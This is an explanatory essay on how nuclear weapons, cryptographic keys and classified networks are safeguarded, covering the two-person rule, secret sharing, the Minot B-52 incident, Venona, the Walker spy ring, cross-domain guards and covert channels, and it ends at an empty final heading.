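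According to the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and it decided to let one officer sleep on duty to ease the extra load. It then needed a way to stop the other officer from launching alone, so technicians removed the enabling code from the launch centres and fitted new panels that required a code from outside, sent only with a launch order.

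*Nuclear Command and Control* mentions another view, that the zeros were "just the use control code". That would hardly help the Air Force's case. The manuals and the command's history support Blair on the point that matters for security, that before 1977 a crew already had everything it needed to launch. A lock gives no protection against someone who holds the code, whatever the digits are. The Minuteman force got an effective lock only because the two-person rule was relaxed.

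### Any two of several

Once the crews actually lost access to the codes, the risk of being unable to launch when ordered became more serious. From the late 1970s, planners worried that a Soviet strike on the country's leaders might leave the arsenal intact but useless. One remedy is to let several senior people release a weapon together. The simplest way is to give each of two people half of the code. But if the code has 12 digits, a corrupt holder has to guess only the other six, which reduces the possibilities from a trillion to a million. And if either holder dies, half of the code is lost.

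In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a better method, known as secret sharing. It uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, while one point does not. Suppose the code is 7. The designer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

*y* = 7 + 3*x*

The code is the height of the line at *x* = 0. The first officer receives the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). If the first and third officers combine their points, they find that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so the code is 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs get the same answer.

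The first officer knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). If the slope is 4, the code is 6, and if the slope is 5, the code is 5, but the officer has no reason to think one code is more likely than another. Practical schemes do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes every possible code equally likely to someone with a single share. A faster computer therefore doesn't help an attacker who has only one share, as with the toy scheme for authenticating orders.

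More complicated rules need more dimensions. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of a hypothetical British rule that lets any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals arm a weapon if the prime minister is dead. The designer draws a line through the code and gives each minister a point on it, then draws a plane through that line and gives each general a point elsewhere on the plane. Two ministers can reconstruct the line. Three generals, or two generals and a minister, can reconstruct the plane, because three points fix a plane.

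Military systems typically require any two of *n* keyholders, with *n* large enough to allow for casualties. If each keyholder has a 30% chance of being put out of action in a war, two specific officers will both be available only 49% of the time. If any two of five are enough, the figure rises to 97%. But five keyholders form ten pairs that could conspire instead of one, which weakens the protection against unauthorized use.

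The mathematics guarantees only that someone has brought two shares together. If a commander dies and the deputy inherits his share while already holding another, the deputy can arm the weapon alone. Keeping the shares with different people depends on procedures and on people following them.

### Four checks that failed together

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. It was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), from a panel that advises the Pentagon, traces the error to a late change of plan, in which staff at Minot replaced one set of six missiles with another whose parts were closer to expiry. They updated the movement plan but not the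 documents that crews used for daily work, so the crews collected six missiles that no one had prepared for the flight and that still had their warheads.

Four checks should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage building had to verify what each missile carried before doing anything else, and then the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew each had to verify it again. The first crew did not check properly, and none of the three later groups followed the procedure. A convoy crew at Barksdale followed it and found the warheads. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, they had been missing for 36 hours.

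The Board found that crews had been simplifying the work for years. To save time, they had begun hitching up the trailer before finishing the first check, which should have taken about 45 minutes. The missiles looked the same from outside with or without warheads. Crews had once marked those without warheads with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 they used only a sheet of paper somewhere on the rack. Crews had also stopped signing for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, although those who handled missile warheads still did. When the Board questioned other crews, some did not think "verify" meant physically looking.

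Multiplying the failure rates of successive checks can mislead in the same way as it does for a warhead's safety subsystems. If each of four independent checks misses an error one time in ten, all four miss it with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000. Now suppose that one time in 100 the crews share a shortcut, such as trusting the schedule instead of looking at the missiles, and that this defeats every check. The joint failure probability becomes

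0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

This is about one in 99, a hundred times the simple product. Using eight checks instead of four nearly eliminates the second term but leaves the first, so the risk cannot fall below one in 100 however many checks are added. Making the shared shortcut half as common would roughly halve the risk.

These rates are invented, but Minot had the same kind of common-cause failure. The crews all believed the missiles were harmless, and their shared habits kept them from finding out otherwise. Adding checks can even make each one less reliable, because people tend to be less careful when they know others will also look. Likewise, the two-person rule works well against one bad or careless person but poorly against a mistake that both partners make for the same reason.

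Inspectors should have been a separate line of defence. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) found that inspectors had regularly examined all the areas that failed at Minot, but none had questioned why the handover records had been dropped. The Board said that without those records, a single failure could defeat the system, which the nuclear services had long considered unacceptable. From September 2007 to April 2008, when inspectors should have been most alert, units passed 20 of 21 inspections. A second team, from a Pentagon agency, had taken part and considered five of the units unsatisfactory, but the official ratings did not reflect its view.

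The Board wanted the Air Force to bring back signed handovers with serial numbers and to store nuclear weapons apart from everything else. In the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*, an officer says the Minuteman system has no single points of failure. Missile crews did keep the handover records that bomber crews dropped, but the history of the eight zeros is a reason to ask for evidence of the officer's claim.

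### Outside the guarantee

Neither safeguard restrains the president. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction makes the president the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons, and the two-person rule applies only to the levels below. A code can show that an order is genuine, but not that it is sane or that the president has accurate information. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 believed during the Cuban missile crisis that war had begun, and he wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American carrier. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Either of the other two officers could veto the captain's decision, whereas American launch crews only confirm that an order is valid and carry it out.

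The standards for deliberate misuse are also looser than those for accidents, and contain no probability limit. The 2024 instruction requires measures to "prevent" unauthorized arming or launch, but defines *prevent* as minimising the possibility, without absolute assurance. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) likewise describes measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. The looser standards are reasonable because engineers can measure the temperature at which a weak link melts, but nobody can test officers' loyalty in three million trials to estimate the probability of misuse.

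The 2024 instruction changed what the armed services must defend against. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the program's four basic standards had not changed in substance since 1960, while the weapons had become increasingly dependent on digital technology. The fourth standard had required only "adequate security". It now requires measures against unauthorized access or actions "by physical or digital means" that could lead to the loss, arming or launch of a weapon. The services must also report on cyber threats and on suppliers who might tamper with components.

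The new wording will take effect only after the department and the services have revised their detailed rules. Even the instruction's glossary still defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity to a weapon. The two-person rule rests on the same idea. Two people in a room can watch each other, but they would probably not notice if an intruder elsewhere had altered the software they both rely on. Attackers could also feed false warnings to the people who give the orders, and coded locks would not stop the resulting orders because the codes would be correct.

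US policy leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to a human, the president, even as AI enters the systems that inform and transmit that decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, reports that parts of nuclear command and control already use AI. It urges the government to keep insisting that AI may not have launch authority, and to set tight limits on tools that advise decision-makers. Participants considered AI in weapons research less risky than AI that advises leaders on a launch, and one valued slow human channels because they leave time to step back from a crisis. The report also recommends new reviews and authorization before a tool built for maintenance or logistics moves closer to the launch decision.

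## Keys that protect classified communications

Launch orders and unlock codes have to reach crews without an enemy reading or forging them, so the military encrypts them, along with most of its other sensitive traffic. Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret value that the sender and receiver share. Engineers assume that an enemy will eventually capture or copy the encryption machine, so only the key's secrecy protects the messages.

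Governments guard keys more strictly than most of the messages they protect. A spy who steals a key can read every message encrypted with it, including old ones that the spy's government recorded and kept, whereas a stolen message reveals only its own contents. The owners may never find out, because a copied key goes on working normally. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and the Walkers*, a country that can secretly read an enemy's communications has a source of "unparalleled accuracy and utility", which could decide a war. Some modern systems limit the loss by creating a new key for each conversation and erasing it afterwards.

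### A cipher that nobody can break

In a paper of 1949 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proved that a cipher called the one-time pad gives perfect secrecy. An interceptor who sees the scrambled message, or ciphertext, learns nothing about what it says. In symbols, for every possible message *M* and ciphertext *C*,

P(*M* | *C*) = P(*M*)

The left side is the probability of the message once the interceptor has seen the ciphertext, and the right side is its probability beforehand.

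Suppose a codebook lists 17 for "attack" and 42 for "retreat". The sender and receiver hold identical pads of random digits, and the next two digits are 58. The sender adds the pad to the message one digit at a time and drops any tens, so 1 + 5 gives 6, and 7 + 8 gives 15, which becomes 5. The ciphertext is 65. The receiver subtracts 58 in the same way and gets 17.

An interceptor who sees 65 knows that the message is "attack" if the pad was 58 and "retreat" if it was 23. Every two-digit pad has the same chance, one in 100. If the interceptor already thought that "attack" was 80% likely and "retreat" 20%, the probability of "attack" after seeing 65 is

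(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.8

The interception has changed nothing. A faster computer would not help either, because trying all 100 pads simply produces all 100 possible messages.

The proof holds only if the pad is random, at least as long as the message, secret from everyone else and never reused. Shannon showed that this much key is unavoidable. With only 50 possible keys for 100 possible messages, a given ciphertext could stand for at most 50 messages, and an interceptor could rule out the rest.

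Perfect secrecy does not prevent forgery. An enemy who guesses that 65 means "attack" can add 35, the difference between the code numbers for "attack" and "retreat", without carrying, and pass on 90 instead. The receiver subtracts the key, 58, without borrowing, gets 42 and retreats.

One-time pads are hard to use because the two sides must share, in advance, a key as long as all the messages they will ever send. Most networks instead use machines that stretch a short key into a long stream of digits that look random. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try, but nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break these ciphers than trying every key. People trust them because long efforts to find a faster way have failed.

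### How the Soviet Union lost perfect secrecy

During the Second World War, Soviet diplomats and spies encrypted their cables by replacing words with numbers from a codebook and then adding digits from a one-time pad. The rules required clerks to use each page of a pad only once. But in early 1942 the Soviet plant that made the pads printed about 35,000 pages twice, probably because it could not keep up with wartime demand, and the copies went into pads for different users. A clerk who followed the rules had no way of knowing that a clerk in another office held the same page.

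US Army codebreakers began to study the cables in February 1943, and that autumn they found signs that some pad pages had been used twice. Reuse is disastrous because subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels out the pad. Suppose one clerk encrypts 17 with the pad 58, adding each pair of digits without carrying, and sends 65. Another encrypts 42 with the same pad and sends 90. Subtracting 65 from 90, digit by digit without borrowing, gives 35, which is also the difference between the two messages. An interceptor who guesses that the first message is 17, the code for "attack", can add 35 to get 42, the code for "retreat". In longer messages, a wrong guess usually turns the other text into nonsense, so the interceptor can reject it.

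The codebreakers still had to reconstruct the codebooks, and they couldn't read much of the spies' traffic until 1946. Their project, later named Venona, continued until 1980 and recovered all or part of about 3,000 messages. It helped identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Soviet agents reported the project to Moscow in the late 1940s, but by then the Americans had copies of the cables.

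Shannon's theorem did not apply to the duplicated pages. The users could not have discovered this by checking the mathematics or how they had used the pages, because the mistake had happened at the printing plant.

### The life of a key

The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) limited key production to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US communications, and the armed services' own cryptologic branches. Under the Department of Defense's *Communications Security* (2021), the NSA runs the plants that print keys and the facilities that manage electronic ones.

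Accounting for a paper key begins at the plant that makes it. Under the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), each edition of a key has a title, and most items also carry a serial number. A central office tracks the most tightly controlled items by number from production to destruction, and everyone who takes custody of one signs for it. Some unclassified keys are tracked this way too, because a key's accounting category does not depend on its classification. Under the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), account managers count centrally tracked items every six months and check the count against the central office's records. Auditors inspect each account every two years, sometimes unannounced.

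For shipping, the Navy wraps keys twice, puts nothing on the outer wrapper that would reveal the contents, and packs the keys separately from the machines that use them. A package may normally contain no more than four editions of a key that changes at least once a quarter. The U.S. Air Force normally gave users at most a month's supply. These rules limit how much a thief can take at once. One type of canister holds a tape of 31 segments, each valid for a day, so someone who copies the whole tape can read a month of traffic rather than the one day that a single segment would expose.

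The U.S. Army gives top secret keys special safeguards because the loss of one can expose everything it protects. The services apply *two-person integrity* to these keys, which works like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Whenever anyone handles such a key, two people must keep each other and the key in view.

A top secret key that is not in use is locked behind two combinations. No manager may know both, and nobody may set or test both. If one person does learn both, the unit must change them, count everything in the safe and report the incident. The U.S. Navy also keeps a record of each combination for emergencies, wrapped in foil and sealed in an envelope that shows tampering. Both envelopes may be stored in the same safe with a single lock. A person with access to that safe could therefore get both combinations alone, so the Navy relies here on detecting a theft rather than preventing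 it. The thief would have to break the seals, which staff inspect at least once a month.

The Navy also makes many exceptions to two-person integrity, including for keys classified secret or below, for certain mobile units in the field, and while crews load keys into an aircraft's equipment. Army commanders may modify the rule in combat zones. The services accept more risk from a lone insider in these cases because they need communications to work where a second cleared person or a double-locked safe may not be available.

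Each segment of key has a *cryptoperiod*, the time during which it is valid. Users must normally destroy an issued segment within 12 hours of its expiry, because an enemy who obtains an old key can decrypt any recorded traffic that used it. Two people must destroy physical keys together. They may burn paper to white ash, pulp it or put it through an approved shredder. Tape from canisters contains a layer of plastic, so they must burn it or use an approved disintegrator. They must also check the canister for any segments left inside.

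Staff must report lost keys, improper destruction, signs of tampering and any lapse in two-person integrity. If there is substantial evidence that an enemy has a key, the official in charge of the network normally replaces it at once and, where warranted, orders a review of messages sent under it. But the U.S. Army allows a commander to keep using a compromised key if no replacement is available or if a change could harm operations, for example by cutting off distant units that cannot get the new key. The commander then knowingly accepts some risk. Planners of nuclear command face much the same dilemma, because they also need communications to work when needed.

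These procedures are good at revealing that a key is missing and at limiting how long it is useful. They are much weaker against an authorized key handler who makes copies. If the handler photographs a key list, the next count will still find the original in the safe with the right serial number.

### The Walker ring

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, exploited this weakness by selling cryptographic material to the Soviet Union. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* dates the sales from at least 1967 until he left the Navy in 1976, while Air Mobility Command's *COMSEC vital to mission accomplishment* gives 1968 as the start. Walker recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist, who kept the ring supplied with keys after Walker retired. Walker's brother and son were the other two members. The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, at least 17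 years after the espionage began.

ISCAP, the US panel that hears declassification appeals, has released part of an internal NSA history that covers the Walker case. When FBI agents asked the NSA to interpret Walker's personnel file, the agency found that he had had access to a huge number of keys and machines, and concluded that the country had a big problem if he was a spy. The Navy relied largely on two related cipher machines, the KW-7 and the KW-37, so their keys could decrypt much of its traffic. North Korea had captured KW-7s aboard the US spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, which left the keys as the main protection.

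Walker was exposed by his former wife, Barbara, who contacted the FBI in November 1984, and not by the Navy's own controls. The bureau at first did nothing, apparently in part because she was an alcoholic, but agents in Norfolk, Virginia, eventually took her seriously. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), Walker thought that the spying might have continued without her. If staff had counted the keys every six months, as the Army does now, they would have done so about 35 times while the ring was active. The key lists would have passed every count, because photographing them left the originals in place. Replacing keys frequently limits the damage from a single theft, but it did not help much here because Walker and Whitworth could copy the new keys as they arrived.

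According to Air Mobility Command, the Soviet Union deciphered more than one million classified messages. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said a senior colleague had told him that the information would have been "devastating" to the United States in a war. His testimony is second-hand, and he returned to the Soviet Union a few months after defecting. The claim was also never tested, because the two countries did not go to war.

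The NSA had worried about such a theft before it knew of Walker. In the late 1960s the KGB set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, and the NSA learned that 20 of the department's officers were working full time on North Americans. The NSA inferred that the KGB had probably recruited some Americans with access to keys. David Boak, the head of the NSA's communications security branch, led a study that found keys highly vulnerable and urged every effort to protect them better.

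NSA specialists also discovered that the Navy was misusing the KW-7 and KW-37. Above a certain volume of traffic, an enemy might be able to break the ciphers without stealing any keys, and the Navy routinely sent six times that volume. It had divided its worldwide traffic between only two basic networks, one for the Atlantic and one for the Pacific. Fearing that the Navy would never change its habits, NSA technicians began to design an extra circuit board to make the KW-7 safe at the higher volume. Like the Soviet pads, the machines were secure only if users limited how much they sent under the same key.

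Boak's study had called for better protection of keys before the Walker arrests, according to the history that ISCAP released, so the NSA already knew of the problem. The arrests probably gave that advice much more force. Writers on the case commonly credit it with two reforms, two-person integrity for top secret keys and the move from paper to electronic distribution, but the history suggests that the case was not their only source.

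Two-person integrity would have made Walker's work harder, because he would have had to photograph keys in front of a colleague. But it would not have stopped two spies on the same team. This was a realistic danger, since Walker recruited another specialist with access to keys.

### Fewer readable keys

Electronic distribution reduces the number of people who ever hold a key in readable form. In the system the U.S. Army describes, the sending office encrypts the new key with the receiving office's *public key*, a published value that can encrypt messages but not decrypt them. Only the receiving office has the private key needed for decryption. A courier or technician who handles the encrypted key can copy it but cannot read it. Some cipher machines decrypt a new key internally and give their operators no way to extract it.

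Readable keys remain in use, however. Army account managers still load unencrypted keys into portable devices, which users carry to their radios and other equipment. In 2017 the Navy still listed paper key lists and one-time pads among its keying material.

Electronic keys also make old accounting methods harder to apply. The U.S. Navy system gives an electronic key an accounting number only if the key may not be copied and may be moved only once. A single manager may delete a key from the main key-management computer without a witness, because the computer logs the action and the person responsible. The logging software is therefore part of the trusted computing base, since the Navy now relies on it instead of a witness.

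### Two commercial layers in place of one government device

Organisations that protect keys accept that cost and convenience matter. The U.S. Navy says its policy aims to balance timely support for users worldwide with better security and lower costs. The NSA conceded more to practicality when it chose encryption equipment.

The stricter way to protect classified traffic is with a device built for the government and certified by the NSA. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the government's most sensitive networks, also allows an alternative. Its instruction *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) permits two or more layered commercial products in place of one such device, if the NSA approves the combination. The NSA does this through its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, and NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified* states that agency policy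 is to consider this programme first.

The NSA's *Capability Packages* sets out approved designs, most of which the agency last updated in March 2026. When two offices connect over an untrusted network, one device encrypts the data and a second, independent device encrypts the result. At the other end, a matching pair removes the layers in reverse order. An attacker who breaks the outer layer finds only the inner ciphertext. The NSA also accepts two independent layers of commercial encryption for stored files classified up to top secret.

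The second layer adds much less protection if a single failure, such as a flaw in software that both products use, can defeat both. Neither layer protects against an intruder who controls the user's computer and reads the data before it is encrypted, but a single government-built device would have the same limitation.

The programme handles risk much as ordinary security does. For stored data, the NSA says it aims for a level of assurance "sufficient" for protecting classified information. It writes a classified risk assessment for each design, which officials can consult before deciding whether a system meets their needs. Outsiders cannot see these assessments, so they cannot tell how much protection, if any, the government gives up by using commercial products.

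The argument for commercial equipment is about security as well as economics, since a product that receives regular updates may be safer in practice than a better-designed device that nobody can replace. The Department of Defense wants electronics that its staff can routinely update or replace, instead of fixed designs that last more than a decade. The KW-7, which entered service in 1963, showed how hard it can be to correct a weakness once the whole Navy depends on one machine.

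The government has been slower to relax its control of keys than of the devices that use them. *Cryptographic High Value Products* created a category of approved devices that need less paperwork and control than traditional cipher machines. CNSS limited these devices to information classified secret or below, and users must still handle and account for keys under the normal rules when the devices protect national security systems.

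Quantum computers may increase the need for that older discipline. A sufficiently large one could break the public-key methods that many commercial products use to agree on keys, and an enemy could record traffic now and read it later, as the Venona codebreakers did. The 2026 designs add quantum-resistant algorithms as "objective" requirements, the programme's term for features it prefers but does not yet require. The NSA also lets customers use secret keys that both ends share in advance. These can resist a quantum computer, but someone has to generate them, deliver them to both ends and prevent copying along the way.

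## Guards between networks of different classification

Encryption protects a message in transit but doesn't keep secrets from a recipient who lacks clearance. Governments therefore keep unclassified, secret and top secret work on separate computer networks. Leaving these networks unconnected would be safest, but staff on a secret network need weather data and software updates from outside, and they have to send warnings to people who aren't cleared to see secrets. An incoming file may carry an attack, and an outgoing file may contain classified information.

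A cross-domain guard connects two networks of different classification and passes only the data its rules allow. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's counterpart to the NSA, lists uses such as sending fixed-format messages between government and military systems and moving business files into or out of isolated systems. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a set of Pentagon slides (Adam, 2024), distinguishes guards from firewalls, which connect networks of the same classification level. A guard lets through only a few services, such as email and file transfer, and the government has to test and approve it before use.

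A guard, like the strong link in a nuclear weapon, is a deliberate opening in a barrier. But a strong link has to recognise only one pattern of pulses, while a guard has to sort an endless variety of documents into harmless and harmful, including some written to fool it.

### One document's passage through a guard

Suppose a flood has cut off a town, and an analyst on a secret network wants to send a report and a map to a relief agency on an unclassified one. Designs differ, but a typical guard begins with a *protocol break*. It ends the network connection, takes each file out of the data packets that carried it and discards the packets. If the file passes every check, the guard puts it in new packets on the other side. This keeps malformed packets and anything hidden in packet headers from reaching the unclassified network.

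The guard then checks the file's format. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US agencies, rules out relying on a file's name to identify its type. The guard has to compare the contents with the specification for that type and reject whatever does not conform. Files can contain other files, such as a spreadsheet inside a document inside a compressed archive, so the guard limits nesting to what its tools can inspect. It must decrypt or block encrypted material, because its filters cannot read it.

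Content filters next check for listed words, such as the code names of operations, and for hidden text, malicious code and values outside an allowed range. A filter for the flood report might accept only map coordinates near the town.

Many guards also rebuild the file. Everfox, which sells guards, describes software that extracts a description of a PDF, discards the original and makes a new PDF from the description. This removes any attack hidden in the original's structure, even one nobody has seen before. NIST considers this kind of conversion one of the most effective ways to stop attacks and many types of leak. As with Sandia's warhead design, engineers no longer have to predict the exact danger. But the program that reads the original is still exposed to any attack it contains. Tutin, writing for the software company Glasswall, describes a remedy based on advice from Britain's National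 Cyber Security Centre, in which software converts the file and separate, simpler hardware verifies the result.

Rebuilding a file doesn't change its meaning, so a secret written in plain English gets through. The guard therefore compares the document's classification label with the destination's classification level. It would stop a report marked "secret" and pass one marked "unclassified", but it cannot check whether the analyst chose the right label.

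NIST allows for human review when a machine cannot make the whole decision. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and wants a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, to authorize data before it leaves a secret or top secret system. A reviewer might notice that a flood map reveals the route of a surveillance aircraft, which no list of forbidden words would catch. But they would not see a message hidden in slight changes to the map's colours, so the automatic steps are still needed.

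If the report passes, the guard releases it to the unclassified network and records what each filter did. If it fails, the guard blocks it or quarantines it until someone decides what to do with it. Incoming files go through similar steps, with more attention to malicious code and less to labels.

### One-way links

Many guards include a one-way hardware link, or *data diode*. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so data can travel in just one direction. Even an intruder who takes over every computer on both networks cannot send data back through the fibre, because the receiving end has no light source.

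An attacker who finds a bug in software that enforces one-way traffic may be able to change the program, but reversing a data diode requires physically reaching it and rewiring it. The diode's trusted computing base is also very small, because the one-way guarantee depends only on the link and on the absence of any other connection. Engineers can check the parts by eye.

The guarantee covers only one of the guard's two tasks. A diode that only lets data into a secret network prevents leaks through that link but still lets attacks in, while one that only lets data out blocks incoming attacks but could carry away every secret on the network. GCSB's *Diodes*, part of New Zealand's government security manual, advises agencies to monitor how much data crosses, because a sudden change may indicate malicious activity.

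One-way links are also awkward to use. Most internet software relies on the receiver to confirm that data has arrived, which a diode makes impossible. Computers on each side have to imitate the missing replies, and the sender may have to transmit everything several times without any confirmation that it arrived.

When a guard has to move data both ways, designers can use two one-way paths, each enforced by a diode, as Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes. The two diodes form a two-way connection, so the hardware no longer guarantees that nothing gets out. It can still force all traffic in each direction through the filters for that direction. Everfox also builds some checks into hardware logic and claims that software flaws cannot undermine them. If so, an attacker cannot rewrite the checks, but the designers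 may still have chosen the wrong rules.

### Raise the Bar

The NSA sets the requirements for US guards through a programme called Raise the Bar. According to Adam, the office that runs it has operated since 2017 and formally replaced an older one in February 2019. Green Hills Software, an operating system supplier, dates the first Raise the Bar standards to 2018. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the programme as a strategy for improving how people design, develop, assess, install and use guards. The programme covers every guard that protects US classified information and every guard sold for export.

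The NSA updates the requirements every year to address new threats and newly discovered flaws, so a guard that met the strictest standard five years ago may be inadequate now, even if it has not been modified. Walske's limits for warheads, by contrast, have hardly changed since 1968, because hazards such as lightning and burning fuel do not adapt to defenses.

The detailed requirements are on a restricted government site, but the central principle is public. Suppliers such as Forcepoint, in *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?*, refer to it as RAIN, which stands for redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. NIST's catalogue spells out what these words demand:

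- Each type of data needs redundant and independent filters. Independent filters use different code and different supporting libraries, for example JPEG libraries from two vendors, and run as separate processes.
- The filters stand in a single line, which ensures that they are "non-bypassable and always invoked". Parallel branches could let a file reach the exit without meeting every filter.
- The programs that carry files from one line of filters to the next do as little as possible, so that engineers can be confident they work correctly.

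These rules address the kind of common-cause failure that occurred at Minot, where crews could skip checks and shared the same bad habits. A machine that physically cannot pass a file around a filter prevents skipped checks. Writing the filters' code separately makes shared faults less likely, but two teams may still misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Privileged administrators are another shared weakness, because NIST's catalogue allows them to configure filters and turn them off under set conditions.

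Laboratories test all the features of a new guard, including those the customer does not intend to use. When the developer changes an approved guard, the laboratories test the changes and the repairs to any problems they find. Further tests take place where the guard will operate.

The White House's January 2022 memorandum on the cybersecurity of military, intelligence and other national security systems directed the NSA to make agencies report on their guards. Agencies had to confirm that they had installed the latest patches, report their progress in upgrading to versions that comply with Raise the Bar, and identify any funding shortfalls that hindered the upgrades. The order suggests that some guards in service did not yet comply. Agency heads may still grant exceptions for some systems if they explain why they accept the extra risk.

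### Covert channels

Filters can inspect only the data that people openly send, so they can't inspect a *covert channel*, which passes information through a mechanism not designed for communication. A malicious program with access to secrets might fill a shared disk to signal a 1 and leave space to signal a 0. Another program, without such access, then tries to save a file and learns one bit from whether it succeeds. The first program could instead create a timing channel by slowing the computer down at chosen moments. Timing channels also affect formally verified kernels.

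The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) graded computer systems from division D, for minimal protection, to division A, for systems with a formally verified design. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* set out how much leakage was tolerable in any computer that handled several classifications at once. It treated a channel of more than 100 bits per second as "high" because many terminals of the time ran at about that rate. Channels below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Under the guideline, a system should also be able to record, wherever possible, the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

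The reason for tolerating slow channels was cost. Many were deeply embedded in the design of the computer, and slowing them further often made the machine slower for legitimate users. Whether the limits were strict depends on what the attacker wants to steal:

| Rate of the channel | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a one-megabyte report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours |
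| 1 bit per second | 4.3 minutes | 93 days |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 2.5 years |

A channel just inside the "acceptable" limit is nearly useless for copying an archive, but it can leak an encryption key in a few minutes. The attack is harder than the channel's speed suggests. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that sending a single bit may take considerable processing, and that a noisy channel needs error correction. The attacker must also first get a malicious program onto the secret side.

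Permitted messages can also leak secrets. Suppose a guard passes one position report a minute from a secret network to an ally, and malicious software controls the last digit of one coordinate. Every digit is valid, so every report passes. Each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 78 reports can leak a 256-bit key in less than 80 minutes. That rate, about 0.055 bits per second, is below even the 1985 threshold for auditing. The guard could round off the last digit, but then the ally would get less accurate positions.

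### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under the 1985 criteria, a good rating for a product did not by itself permit its use in a particular place. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) also separates rating a product from approving its use. A later version of Adam's slides, from October 2024, still lists the 2015 policy as the governing one.

A certified laboratory first assesses the guard's design and configuration, and the NSA carries out or oversees attempts to break in. A guard that passes can be added to a list of approved products. Developers and owners must deal with all high-risk findings from the laboratory and the break-in attempts before assessors test the guard at its site. The site test is needed because a sound guard can still leak if its rules are badly chosen.

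The official responsible for the local system and a department-wide committee, or a group it has delegated the decision to, then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The committee is involved because a weak guard at one base endangers everyone who shares the network behind it. They can approve a connection for up to three years, with a review every year. Where data moves from unclassified to secret to top secret networks, the policy suggests using a different guard at each boundary, so that one flaw does not open both boundaries.

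The policy requires officials to balance the operational need for each connection against its risk. It sets no maximum probability of a leak comparable to the one-in-a-million limit for a warhead in an accident. Such a number would be hard to justify because attackers choose their files after studying the defence, and a laboratory cannot fairly sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Officials can also grant interim approval within 24 to 48 hours for an urgent mission. A unit may use a guard that is not on the approved list if it obtains an exception and plans to replace the guard. If a guard is found operating without approval, commanders must be told immediately, but they then decide whether to disconnect it.

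### Price, delay and narrow choice

Adam estimates that developing a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and advises agencies to buy or modify an existing one if they can. Laboratory assessment alone can take months, as AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reports it did for one of its guards. Owners then have to patch the guard for as long as they use it and replace parts that suppliers no longer support. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a gateway also takes on the highest classification of the networks it connects, so its owners have to protect the whole device to that level.

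Guards work best with rigid formats. A filter can check every field of a position report against a short list of rules, but NIST acknowledges that free text, images, video and audio are poorly suited to rules about classification. Users therefore have to accept a few formats or wait for a human reviewer. Adding filters makes the wait longer. If two independent filters each wrongly stop 2% of harmless files, together they stop almost 4%, and a reviewer has to check each one.

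Over-classification adds to the burden. An analyst who marks the flood report "secret" to be on the safe side faces few immediate consequences, but the guard will then block it, however harmless it is, and the relief agency gets nothing until someone with the right authority changes the label. A stricter guard cannot correct a mistaken label and will enforce it more reliably.

When the approved route is too slow or does not exist, people find other ways to move data. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes how US defence staff burned software onto CDs to carry it between unclassified and classified systems. In 2025 the Pentagon's network agency got approval to use a cloud-based guard for these transfers. The Pentagon's slides list fewer leaks and infections from removable media among the reasons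 to install a guard. A guard so strict that staff go back to carrying discs may leave the network less secure than a more convenient one would.

### Leaks that went around the guard

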